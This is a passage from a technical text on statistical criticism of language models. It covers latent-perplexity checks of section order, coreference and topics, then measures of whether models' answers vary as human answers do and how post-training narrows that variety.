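A medical paper could put its discussion before its methods and still have ordinary sentence lengths, word frequencies and grammar. Most of the checks described so far would miss this, because section order can't be counted directly. An analyst must first infer from the words what each section is. The topic of a document, the events of a plot and the person "she" refers to must also be inferred, and all of these are called latent variables. Criticism in latent space means inferring such variables and checking whether they follow the expected distribution.

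### Comparing inferred variables with a model's assumptions

Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, start from the principle that if a model fits, latent values inferred from real data should look like draws from the model's prior for them. This holds because there are two equivalent ways to draw a latent value $u$ together with data $x$:

$$p(u)\,p(x \mid u) = p(x)\,p(u \mid x).$$

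One can draw $u$ from the prior and then generate $x$, or start with $x$ and draw $u$ from its posterior given $x$. If the data came from the model, the values of $u$ follow the prior either way.

In the earlier Gamma-Poisson model of sentence lengths, the rates follow a Gamma distribution with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 11.8. For a sentence of 40 words, the posterior for the rate has a mean of 37.5 and a standard deviation of 5.7. To check the model, we draw one rate at random from the posterior of each of the 200 sentences and compare the pooled rates with the assumed Gamma distribution. If they form two clusters, the real sentences come in two kinds that the model doesn't account for. We need random draws because the posterior means would have a standard deviation of only about 10.9, so even a correct model would appear to misfit if we used them instead.

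This method needs no replicate data sets, and it describes misfit in terms of the model's own parts, which helps with repairs. Seth and colleagues applied it to monthly measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. Their first model assumed only that the level varied smoothly, and the check rejected it with a p-value of $4\times10^{-10}$. Some of the largest unexplained values belonged to patterns that repeated about once a year, so they added a yearly cycle. The p-value rose to 0.08, but the remaining misfit suggested an upward trend. Adding that trend raised the p-value to 0.55.

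An earlier, more laborious method also shows which level of a hierarchical model is wrong. Dey, Gelfand and colleagues (1998), in *A simulation-intensive approach for checking hierarchical models*, simulate many data sets from the model and fit the model to each one. Each fit gives a posterior for any chosen discrepancy, and the analyst checks whether the posterior from the real data is unusual among the simulated ones. For sentence lengths, one discrepancy could measure how far the lengths are from their own rates, and another how far those rates are from the average rate.

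Dey and colleagues tried this on three artificial data sets, each with one planted fault. They located all three faults, but in one case the method also suggested a fault that wasn't there. A posterior predictive check (PPC) detected only one of the three. One data set per fault is limited evidence, but the example shows that checking levels separately can find faults that a PPC misses.

Separating the levels requires enough data at each. Dey and colleagues show that when each group has only one observation, the errors at the two levels can be almost perfectly negatively correlated. For example, a very long sentence could have an unusual rate, or it could be an unusual draw from an ordinary rate. If each author had a single rate, several sentences by the same author would help to distinguish the two.

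### A separate critic

Seth and colleagues check a model using its own latent variables, but a language model has no variable labelled with the section of a document, such as the results section. *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation* (Deng, Kuleshov and Rush, 2022) therefore uses a second model, the critic, to supply the latent variables. The critic can be far worse than the language model at generating text, because it only has to describe one aspect of a document.

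The critic has a prior $P_c(z)$ for the latent variables and a distribution $P_c(x \mid z)$ for the text given those variables. After fitting it to real text, one infers the latent variables of each text $x$ and calculates how improbable they are under the prior:

$$T_c(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_c(z\mid x)} \log P_c(z).$$

When $z$ is a sequence of $M$ states, such as section types, one averages $T_c$ over many texts and computes

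$$\text{latent perplexity} = \exp\big(T_c/M\big).$$

Suppose an article has four sections, and the critic assigns the four steps between section types probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The article's latent perplexity is $(0.8\times0.6\times0.9\times0.7)^{-1/4}$, or about 1.35. If the third step instead had a probability of 0.02, the latent perplexity would be about 3.5. The check then compares the latent perplexity of generated texts with that of real texts under the same critic.

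Latent perplexity depends on the probability that the critic assigns to generated text, so it directly penalizes structures that people rarely write. Ordinary perplexity is based on held-out likelihood, which penalizes such output only weakly, as the mixture of good text and noise in the first section showed.

Deng and colleagues began with an artificial language whose structure they knew. Each text came from a chain of 50 hidden states of 256 possible kinds, and the probability of each state depended only on the one before it. Each state produced a string of 4 to 11 tokens, and no string could come from two different states, so the states could be inferred without error. They trained a transformer and a hidden semi-Markov model on 51,200 of these texts. The hidden semi-Markov model has explicit hidden states and is the kind of model that generated the data.

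| | Token perplexity | Latent perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| True source | 1.99 | 44.30 |
| Hidden semi-Markov model | 2.05 | 47.24 |
| Transformer | 2.28 | 64.80 |

(The paper reports the transformer's latent perplexity as 66.80 in the text but 64.80 in the table.) Deng and colleagues conclude that the transformer was nearly as good at predicting the next token but had not learned how the states follow one another. That is a little generous to the transformer, because its token perplexity is 15% above the true value. Token perplexity also ranked the two models correctly, but it could not show where the error was. The transformer's latent score is worse than the source's by 0.38 nats per state, which is easy to overlook when spread over the seven or eight tokens in an average string, at only about 0.05 nats per token.

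### Section order in real articles

For real text, Deng and colleagues used medical papers from PubMed, scientific papers from arXiv and Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned small versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, each with about 120 million parameters, once on articles with section titles and once on articles without them. They then generated whole articles by ancestral sampling. Before scoring, they deleted any generated titles and used a classifier to infer each section's type from its text. The critic's prior was the probability that one type of section follows another in real articles.

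| Latent perplexity | PubMed | arXiv | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 2.58 | 3.87 | 4.80 |
| GPT-2, trained with titles | 2.68 | 6.72 | 4.67 |
| GPT-2, trained without titles | 3.76 | 9.52 | 5.47 |
| GPT-Neo, trained with titles | 4.17 | 9.01 | 6.48 |
| GPT-Neo, trained without titles | 7.92 | 18.64 | 10.22 |

Word-level perplexity barely reflected these differences. Removing the titles raised GPT-2's perplexity on arXiv only from 13.94 to 14.13. GPT-Neo predicted words better than GPT-2 on PubMed and arXiv, yet it was worse at section order on all three collections.

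Repetition was a common fault. When GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia without titles, the critic gave 7.5% of its transitions between sections a probability below 1%, and a quarter of those transitions repeated the same section type. For instance, a generated article about a township had two demographic sections in a row.

Titles may have helped because the models could not take in enough text at once to see where the previous section had begun. Deng and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles whose sections were all short enough for two neighbours to fit in the model's context. GPT-2's latent perplexity was still closer to the real articles' 4.78 with titles (5.18) than without them (6.24), so limited context can't explain the benefit of titles.

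Deng and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With titles, word perplexity fell from 15.38 to 11.60, while latent perplexity barely changed, from 4.67 to 4.75. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the smallest model already scored about as well as real articles. The versions without titles had room to improve, but their latent perplexity rose slightly, from 5.47 to 5.56, even as their word perplexity fell from 15.84 to 11.99. They caution that much larger models might behave differently.

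Five graduate students rated the PubMed articles to test whether latent perplexity agrees with human judgment. After practising on real articles, they labelled the type of each section and judged whether the order made sense. Each source received between 71 and 128 ratings.

| PubMed articles | Judged coherent | Latent perplexity | MAUVE | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 87% | 2.58 | 0.96 | – |
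| GPT-2, with titles | 88% | 2.68 | 0.90 | 11.38 |
| GPT-2, without titles | 71% | 3.76 | 0.91 | 11.50 |
| GPT-Neo, with titles | 66% | 4.17 | 0.85 | 10.96 |
| GPT-Neo, without titles | 50% | 7.92 | 0.75 | 11.09 |

Latent perplexity ranks the four models in the same order as the raters did. MAUVE, which compares clusters of embeddings, puts the two GPT-2 models almost level even though the raters separated them by 17 points. Word perplexity favours the two models that the raters liked least. (With about 100 ratings each, the difference between 71% and 66% could easily be chance.)

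But the students were told to judge the order of sections and to ignore repeated sentences or obviously wrong numbers. Their ratings support the claim that latent perplexity measures section order, but don't show that it measures how coherent an article seems to an ordinary reader, who would also care about contradictions and missing steps in an argument.

### References to people, and topics

Deng and colleagues built another critic, this one for coreference, the use of several expressions for the same person or thing. They took Wikipedia articles about films and used existing software to link each name and pronoun to a person. They kept only the order of these mentions, the sentence boundaries, and the gender of each name, inferred from the pronouns linked to it. The critic estimated the probability of each mention given the previous four items in the sequence.

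Real articles had a latent perplexity of 6.26, compared with 7.22 for GPT-2 and 6.93 for GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo was therefore closer to real articles on this measure, although it was worse than GPT-2 at section order. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better, scoring between 7.27 and 7.64. Some of the patterns behind the gap were probably mistakes, such as "himself" with nobody nearby for it to refer to. Others were just uncommon, such as repeating a man's name in a sentence that had already referred to him as "his".

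The language models did much better on topics. Deng and colleagues used a correlated topic model, which describes how strongly each of 100 topics features in a document and which topics tend to occur together. An article about poets, for example, is more likely to mention publishers than football. The latent variables here are not a sequence, so the score is $T_c$ itself. The score was 124.7 for real Wikipedia articles and 123.3 for GPT-2's. Articles from a GPT-2 trained on medical papers scored 140.1 under the same critic, so the check could detect a real difference in topics.

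Scores for single documents can help to find bad texts even when the average is good. Among generated arXiv papers, the average score was 161.4 and the two highest were 280.9 and 224.7. Both of those texts had got stuck repeating one phrase.

### Why a model can score below the real data

GPT-2 had a latent perplexity of 4.67 on Wikipedia when real articles had 4.80. That doesn't mean its sections were in better order than those of real articles. The score is a cross-entropy, which rewards a model for choosing the most common structures too often. If $Q$ is the distribution of latent values in the generated text, the average of $T_c$ is

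$$-\sum_z Q(z)\log P_c(z),$$

and this is smallest when $Q$ always picks the value that the critic considers most likely.

Suppose that three types of section follow an introduction in 50%, 30% and 20% of real articles. The latent perplexity of the real data is then 2.80. A model that chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time scores 2.43, and one that always chooses the most common type scores 2.00. The goal is therefore to match the real data's score, not to get the lowest one.

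Even a matching score is weak evidence, because a model that chose the three types 60%, 7% and 33% of the time would also score about 2.80. Deng and colleagues suggest adding a measure of diversity. For section order, the probability of each step is also easy to compare directly, as they did in a diagram of GPT-2's errors.

### Newer models and other hidden structures

Tian, Pan and Peng (2024) applied latent perplexity to Llama 3 and GPT-4 in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*. They wanted to detect generated text, so they collected output from ordinary prompts instead of estimating each model's own distribution. The texts were film synopses, news articles and introductions to scientific papers. An extraction tool listed the words in each text that signal events, such as "quit" in a sentence about an executive leaving a company. The critic's prior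 was a small transformer trained only on the event sequences of human texts.

Generated texts tended to have higher latent perplexity than human ones in every setting tested. With all the settings combined, the chance that a random generated text scored higher than a random human one was 98% for films, 91% for news and 76% for science, where 50% would mean no separation. Prompting the models to plan an outline and then revise their work increased the separation. For news, the chance was 97% with these prompts and 83% with direct generation.

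Much of the difference came from which events the models chose, not from their order. When Tian and colleagues shuffled the events within each text, the separation fell only from 98% to 95% for films, but from 91% to 80% for news, where order mattered more. Both models are now well behind the state of the art, and the gap may have narrowed since.

Planning may improve a story without making its events more typical of human writing. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared the story arcs and turning points of human and generated stories. It reports that models told stories less well than people, but that suspense, emotion and narrative diversity improved when the models reasoned about arcs or turning points while writing.

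*QUDsim* (2025) represents a text's latent structure as the series of implicit questions the text answers. Language models' documents were more similar in this structure to other models' documents than to human ones. This is compatible with the high latent perplexities for events, because texts can closely resemble one another while following a pattern that is rare in human writing.

More recently, Nieth and colleagues compared seven models with human writing using, among other measures, six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. Biber found them by factor analysis, which explains many correlated features through a few latent variables. One dimension runs from involved language, typical of people talking, to informational language, and all the models' conversations were less involved than human ones. Academic texts by every model except Apertus tended to be more narrative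 than those by people, and the models' how-to articles tended to be less persuasive.

None of these comparisons identifies the cause of a difference. *Style over Story* (2025) notes that differences found in studies of generated stories could come from limited ability, biased training data or a systematic preference for certain kinds of story.

### Comparing many models at once

Latent perplexity reduces each model to an average, whereas Barkhof and Aziz compare whole distributions of scores for many models together. They studied 23 variational autoencoders trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper English. The models had the same architecture but different training objectives and settings, which affected how much information about each sentence they stored in the latent numbers that encode it.

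The method starts with a simple analysis model fitted to real sentences. Barkhof and Aziz used a mixture of Poisson distributions for length and a topic model with ten topics for content. Each new sentence $x_*$ then receives a score, its log posterior predictive density:

$$T(x_*) = \log \int p(x_* \mid \phi)\, p(\phi \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\phi.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the real data used for fitting and $\phi$ denotes the parameters of the analysis model, such as the Poisson rates. Under the length model, a sentence of ordinary length scores high and one of 150 words scores very low. Individual scores matter less than whether sentences from each language model have the same distribution of scores as the control group, which is held-out real sentences.

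The distributions had complicated shapes, so Barkhof and Aziz fitted a mixture to all the groups together. If $y$ is a sentence's negative score, its density in group $g$ is

$$f_g(y) = \sum_{k} \pi_{gk}\, N_+(y \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2),$$

where $N_+$ is a normal distribution restricted to positive values. The components, with their means $\mu_k$ and spreads $\sigma_k$, are the same for every group, and only the weights $\pi_{gk}$ differ. Statisticians call this a mixed-membership model. The prior is a Dirichlet process, which in principle allows any number of components, though in practice Barkhof and Aziz capped it at five for the sentence scores. The count-based models in the previous section described each group with a single scalar per feature. Here a group can have several peaks and can differ from the control group at only one of them.

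Shared components also make the groups easy to compare. The KL divergence from the control group $c$ to a model group $m$ has a simple upper bound:

$$D(f_c \,\|\, f_m) \;\le\; \sum_k \pi_{ck} \log\frac{\pi_{ck}}{\pi_{mk}}.$$

The right-hand side measures how well one could tell the groups apart knowing which component each score came from. Not knowing the component cannot make the groups easier to tell apart.

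Suppose the control group has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bound is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 \approx 0.092 \text{ nats}.$$

If the three components don't overlap, the true divergence is also 0.092 nats, and about 50 real sentences would be enough to favour the control distribution over the model's by 100 to 1. If the components overlap heavily, the true divergence could be close to zero. A small bound therefore guarantees that the two distributions of scores are similar, but they can also be similar when the bound is large. Because the weights are uncertain, Barkhof and Aziz calculate the bound for many posterior draws and report the average and spread.

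These weights equal the shares in the example with three section types. Latent perplexity scored that model better than the real data, whereas the divergence penalizes its excess of common types.

### Likelihood and discrepancy in 23 models

In Barkhof and Aziz's comparison, models with higher estimated held-out likelihood did not generally match the control group more closely on length or topic. Some models with nearly the same likelihood had visibly different distributions of topic scores. Barkhof and Aziz compared likelihood with closeness to the control group by eye, using histograms, and did not calculate a correlation.

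Part of the mismatch may come from noise in the likelihood estimates. Nine of the 23 models hardly used their latent numbers, and for these the paper gives a theoretical lower bound on log-likelihood of between −90.6 and −90.0 nats per sentence. Their estimated log-likelihoods ranged more widely, from −93.9 to −86.6. Some fell below the bound, which could not happen if both figures were exact and came from the same data. The ranking of these nine models by estimated likelihood is probably not very meaningful, but the argument that models with equal likelihood can differ in other ways doesn't depend on it.

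Another check tested whether the latent numbers preserved a sentence's properties. Barkhof and Aziz encoded a real sentence and decoded the result into a new one. They then updated the analysis model with the original sentence and scored the new sentence under it. Most of the networks didn't preserve length well. Those whose latent numbers carried the most information preserved it somewhat, but they did worse on topics, both in this check and in the ordinary one. A developer would have to choose which property mattered more, and a single likelihood figure doesn't show that trade-off.

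The score can also miss a change in sentence length. If sentences of 12 and 34 words are equally probable under the length model, they have the same score, so a language model could replace all its 12-word sentences with 34-word ones without changing the distribution of scores. A histogram of lengths would reveal the change, so checking the raw feature as well as the score is useful.

### When the critic is wrong

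All these methods depend on an analyst's choice of hidden structure and on a critic, the tool that infers it. Deng and colleagues partly defend them by pointing out that real and generated texts go through the same procedure, so if the texts had identical distributions, the inferred variables would too, however poor the critic. A difference too large for chance therefore reflects some difference between the texts, though not necessarily in the property the critic is supposed to measure.

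Classification errors show how this can happen. The classifier that Deng and colleagues used was 88% accurate on real Wikipedia sections. Suppose it misclassifies a further 2% of sections in generated articles because their text is vaguer, and each mistake turns two ordinary steps into steps with probability 0.01. Latent perplexity would then rise from 4.80 to about 5.4 even if the sections were in perfect order. That rise is almost as large as the gap between real articles and those of GPT-2 trained without titles.

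The arXiv results deserve particular caution. GPT-2 trained with titles came close to real articles on PubMed and Wikipedia but not on arXiv. The gap could be due to the classifier, which was only 73% accurate on arXiv, or to the language models having far fewer arXiv articles to learn from. The PubMed results are safer because human raters labelled the sections themselves and ranked the models in the same order.

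The coreference software made similar mistakes. In one generated plot, it linked "his" to a henchwoman and so labelled her as male. In another, the critic treated an appropriate "him" as implausible because the man's name had appeared too far back for the critic to take into account.

A critic can also miss a difference. If its prior gives every latent sequence of the same length the same probability, all such texts get the same score and the model can't fail the check. A critic that scores only the transitions between neighbouring sections can't detect that an article returns to its methods after the results, as long as each transition is common.

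The result can also depend on the choice of latent variable. For news articles, Tian and colleagues found a separation of 91% with event words but only 51% with nouns, which is practically no difference between the models' articles and human ones. Someone who had tried only nouns might have concluded that the models' articles had a human-like structure. Trying many latent variables and reporting only the largest difference leads to the problem of multiple checks discussed earlier.

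Latent variables that an algorithm finds by itself may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. But when Deng and colleagues fitted a three-topic model to translations into German, Spanish and French, the topics were the three languages. This let them confirm that a translation system that generates every word independently often mixes languages within a sentence, while an ordinary system rarely does. The ten Penn Treebank topics were less clear. The most prominent words in one included "cancer", "treatment", "federal" and "senate", so a discrepancy involving that topic would be hard to interpret.

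Analysts can test a critic before relying on it. Barkhof and Aziz ran posterior predictive checks on their length and topic models, and on the mixture model they used to compare the groups. For section order, analysts could hand-label a few hundred generated sections and check whether the classifier is as accurate on them as on real ones. If it is less accurate, they could use the hand labels to see how much of the difference in latent perplexity remains without the classifier's errors.

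## Does a model vary its answers as people do?

The checks described so far pool texts written for many prompts, so they can miss faults in the answers to individual prompts. Suppose people split evenly between yes and no on each of 100 questions. A model that always answered yes to 50 of them and no to the other 50 would match the overall share of each answer but get the split wrong on every question. To detect this, we have to check the distribution of answers to a particular prompt, which is a conditional distribution.

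Most datasets have only one human answer per prompt, so they can't show how much people's answers to the same prompt vary. If one person said yes, we can't tell whether everyone would have said yes or only half. This is why held-out likelihood can't separate a model's errors from disagreement among people. When several people answer the same prompt, we can measure how much they disagree and compare that with how much the model's answers vary.

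### Comparing distances between answers

*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) calls this disagreement production variability. It arises because people want to say different things, and because they word the same thing differently. The study covered four tasks: translating 500 English sentences into German, simplifying 2,000 sentences, writing stories from 759 prompts, and replying in 1,028 short dialogues. Each input had at least five human answers.

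Two long answers are almost never identical, so Giulianelli and colleagues measured distances between answers instead of counting matches. They used three measures, based on words, parts of speech and embeddings. For each prompt, they calculated the distances between pairs of human answers, between pairs of model answers, and between human and model answers. If a model answers as people do, the distances on each measure should have the same distribution for all three kinds of pairs.

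For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which people choose 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Let the distance be 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones. Two people then differ with probability

$$1 - (0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.62.$$

If a model chooses the same answers 90%, 10% and 0% of the time, two of its answers differ with probability 0.18, so it varies less than people do. A model that chooses them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time varies as much as people do, with a probability of 0.62, but favours the wrong answers. Comparing its answers with human ones reveals this, because a model answer and a human answer differ with probability 0.69, while two human answers differ with probability 0.62.

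The models tested were small and are now old. They varied less than people in translation and simplification, and more in dialogue and stories. Ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while all ten samples from the translation model used the same phrase. In one dialogue, where someone says they have to take a business call, the human replies were all short permissions such as "Sure! Go ahead." The model's were mostly long statements, including "You don't need a business call. You need a friend." Much of its extra variety therefore came from bad answers.

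Changing the decoding rule usually made little difference. For every task except dialogue, ancestral sampling matched human variety best.

The way researchers collect human answers also affects the comparison. In the dialogue data, each person wrote up to three replies and was told to avoid short, generic ones, which probably increased the variety. The story writers could read one another's work, and one prompt asked them all to use the same fictional world, so their stories were alike in ways that the model had no information about.

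### Comparing next-word distributions

Single words are easier to compare, because people often choose the same one. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used a collection of 55 English passages called the Provo Corpus. At each of 2,687 points in these passages, about 40 people had suggested the next word. Ilia and Aziz sampled next words from several models and measured the total variation distance between the human shares $p$ and the model shares $q$:

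$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|.$$

In the example with three answers, the human shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first model's are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.4. To match the human shares, 40% of the model's probability would have to move to other answers. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the model and the people have no answers in common.

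Small samples inflate this distance. Two groups of 20 people from the population in the example would differ by about 0.17 on average by chance. If a context allowed 100 equally likely next words, two groups of 20 would differ by about 0.83 on average, because few words would come up in both. With 40 people in each group, the averages would still be about 0.12 and 0.72. Even a perfect model would therefore appear to differ from people, especially where many words are possible.

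To allow for this, Ilia and Aziz split the human answers to each context into two groups and measured the distance between them. The average was 0.42, compared with 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. ChatGPT, which had also been post-trained on human feedback, scored 0.76. The human baseline slightly favors the models, because each human group had only about 20 answers, while the model shares came from 40 to 1,000 samples.

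To show what these distances mean, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones. The distances resembled those between groups of people only after about 60% had been replaced. GPT-2 did much better where the context nearly determined the next word, such as after a verb that requires a particular preposition. The gap remained when they compared parts of speech or groups of words with similar meanings.

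Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, gave the opposite impression. It compares a model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. When the right answer was taken to be the word that came next in the passage, the error was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for the human answers. But this measure ignores everything except the top answer. A model could give its top word the right probability, spread the rest over gibberish, and still get a perfect score.

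### Training on several human answers

Models usually see only one continuation of each context in training. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested whether training on several would help models vary their answers as people do. They trained GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B on most of the Provo passages and tested them on the rest. In one version, the models learned from all the human answers in proportion to how often people gave them. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

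| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Original passages only | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One human group against another | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the answers closed about 85% of Mistral's gap to the human baseline and 35% of GPT-2's. Training on the original passages had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from familiarity with this kind of text. In a separate test with GPT-2, about 16 answers per context worked nearly as well as 40.

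Mistral became much worse at completing factual sentences. Groot and colleagues wrote 55 sentence openings, each with only one correct next word, such as the name of the country that first invaded Poland in the Second World War. Mistral's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 13%. But training on the original passages alone had already reduced it to 23%, so most of the loss didn't come from learning to vary.

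### Simulating a group of people

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, tested whether combining several models produces human variety. They used a task in which 106 people had one minute to name words beginning with F. Together the participants gave 1,790 valid answers, including 476 distinct words. The researchers then asked language models to play each participant, and gave the models that person's age, education and number of valid answers.

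A revised version of the study covers 34 models in 45 configurations. The main comparison uses the 21 configurations that kept close to the requested number of words, since longer lists would contain more distinct words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most distinct words, 226. Some newer models produced far fewer, including Claude 4 Sonnet with 74 and Gemini 3 Pro with 73.

Qiu and colleagues simulated mixed groups by choosing a random model's list for each participant, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mixed groups averaged 179 distinct words and never exceeded 214. Mixing added little variety because the models used largely the same words. For an average pair of models, 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the other one. The study covers only one letter and one style of prompt, so a different prompt might produce more variety.

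### How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training often reduces the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The "Think" version was trained to reason step by step before answering, while the "Instruct" version answers directly.

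| Change in variety, as % of the original model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think version was first trained on example answers from only two other models, which probably explains its large initial loss of variety. The Instruct version started from the Think model after that first stage and recovered some variety by training on answers from more sources. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original variety but were much less accurate.

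Varied wording can hide this loss. On story prompts, the Think version's word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Preventing the model from reasoning before it answered did not restore the lost variety.

These percentages are relative to the original model, not to people. Giulianelli and colleagues found that older models' dialogue and stories varied more than people's, so some narrowing could bring a model closer to people. Checking this would require human answers to the same prompts.

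Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen and Llama models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the stories varied in eight respects, such as location, genre and the main character's name. Larger models produced more varied stories than smaller ones before post-training, but generally less varied stories after it.

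One likely cause is typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore traces much of the narrowing to the rating data, not just the training method. The post-training formula from the first section shows how this could work. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters give each a bonus of $a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ because they prefer answers that the original model finds likely. The ideal solution then becomes

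$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+a/\beta}.$$

If $a = \beta$, original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this, because the raters really do prefer familiar answers.

### What restores variety

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for a list of answers with their probabilities, and the user picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends this method, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it works about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's lists of up to 100 answers covered 87% of the valid answers when the prompt asked for probabilities and 93% when it didn't. Springer and colleagues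 found that asking for several stories together increased variety but didn't bring it back to the level of the original models.

A list can also cover the possible answers without matching how often people give them. When Ilia and Aziz asked ChatGPT for 40 possible next words in a single list, its distance from the human answers rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Each word in a list of 40 different words has a share of 2.5%, even if half of the people would choose the same one.

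Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, treat coverage and matching as separate goals. Someone looking for story ideas wants coverage, while someone simulating an opinion poll needs matching, so that each answer appears in the right proportion. They compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, most of them collections of human responses. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

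Their remedy is to train the original model on tasks that have many valid outputs, such as survey answers, poems and random draws. Each training example contains several outputs from the same source. Because their order is random, the model can't predict exactly which comes next, and it does best by spreading its probability over all the likely ones. This training improved the match with the target distribution in 10 of 21 comparisons with the original models and worsened it in one. It also improved coverage. In 100 attempts at tasks with checkable answers, the retrained Gemma produced an average of 40.5 distinct valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the better of its two ordinary versions. The retrained models were generally worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability.

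Springer and colleagues change the initial training too. They add short notes on topic and content to the training documents, so that the model learns to write a note before each text. During post-training, the model learns how to answer given a note, but gets no training on which notes to write. It can therefore keep its original range of subjects while learning to write better answers. The method reduced the loss of variety by up to a factor of six, but a developer can't apply it to a finished model without repeating at least some of the initial training.

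Ordinary training on enough varied human answers can also work. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure repetition by the probability that two independent answers are the same:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2.$$

In the example with three answers, this probability is 0.38 for people and 0.82 for the first model, a ratio of about 2.2. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers repeat more often than people's do.

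Small samples also inflate this measure. If we estimated the shares from 20 people and squared them, the result would average 0.41 instead of 0.38, partly because we would be pairing each person with themselves. Skobelev and colleagues avoid this by counting only pairs of different people. A model fitted to few answers can have the same problem. Even if the errors in its shares average out to zero, its repetition will be too high on average, because random errors raise the average of the squared shares.

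Four models were asked to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started close to 1, but training on a small number of answers raised its ratio to as much as 2.22. After training on more than about 3,000 answers, every model's median was within 10% of the human level on every survey, though individual questions could still be further off. On programming problems, two models started out too varied and two too repetitive, and all four moved towards the human level.

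Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in repetition can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A small gap doesn't imply a small divergence, since a model can repeat itself exactly as often as people do while favouring different answers.

Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more post-training examples reduced variety. The results seem to conflict, but in both studies the models moved towards their training data. The survey data contained thousands of people's answers, while the instruction data covered a narrower range of content than the original training. More training therefore restores human variety only if the new data contain that variety.

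### Should a model match human variation?

Giulianelli and colleagues argue that a text generator should vary as much as people do if it is to be a good statistical model of human writing, though they accept that the best level of variety for a particular application may differ. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) goes further, arguing that researchers should decide for each type of task which differences matter and where answers should be uniform. For instance, some people may get a capital city wrong, but a model that answers questions shouldn't reproduce their mistakes.

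Some of the variety that models lose in post-training consists of errors. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that when they compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions. So post-training removed mostly errors on the programming problems and mostly valid alternatives on the instruction-following test.

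Variety can be useful even when only one final answer is correct. Two versions of Olmo 3 each got about 49% of algebra problems right. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised one version's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7. The version that gained more had twice as much variety among its correct answers.

Others make the opposite mistake of treating variety as a sign of error. They use semantic entropy, a popular measure of uncertainty that is high when a model's answers vary widely in meaning, and take a high value as a warning. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, object that many prompts have several good answers. Asked "What is a date?", a model might describe a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. These answers have high semantic entropy, though all are adequate. Low semantic entropy doesn't show that answers are correct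 either, since a model could repeat the same nonsense every time.

They propose measuring the share of sampled answers that a judge considers adequate. In tests with older models, this share predicted whether an answer would be correct better than semantic entropy did, on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. But a model that always described the fruit would also get a perfect score, so the measure can't replace a comparison with people when the range of answers matters.

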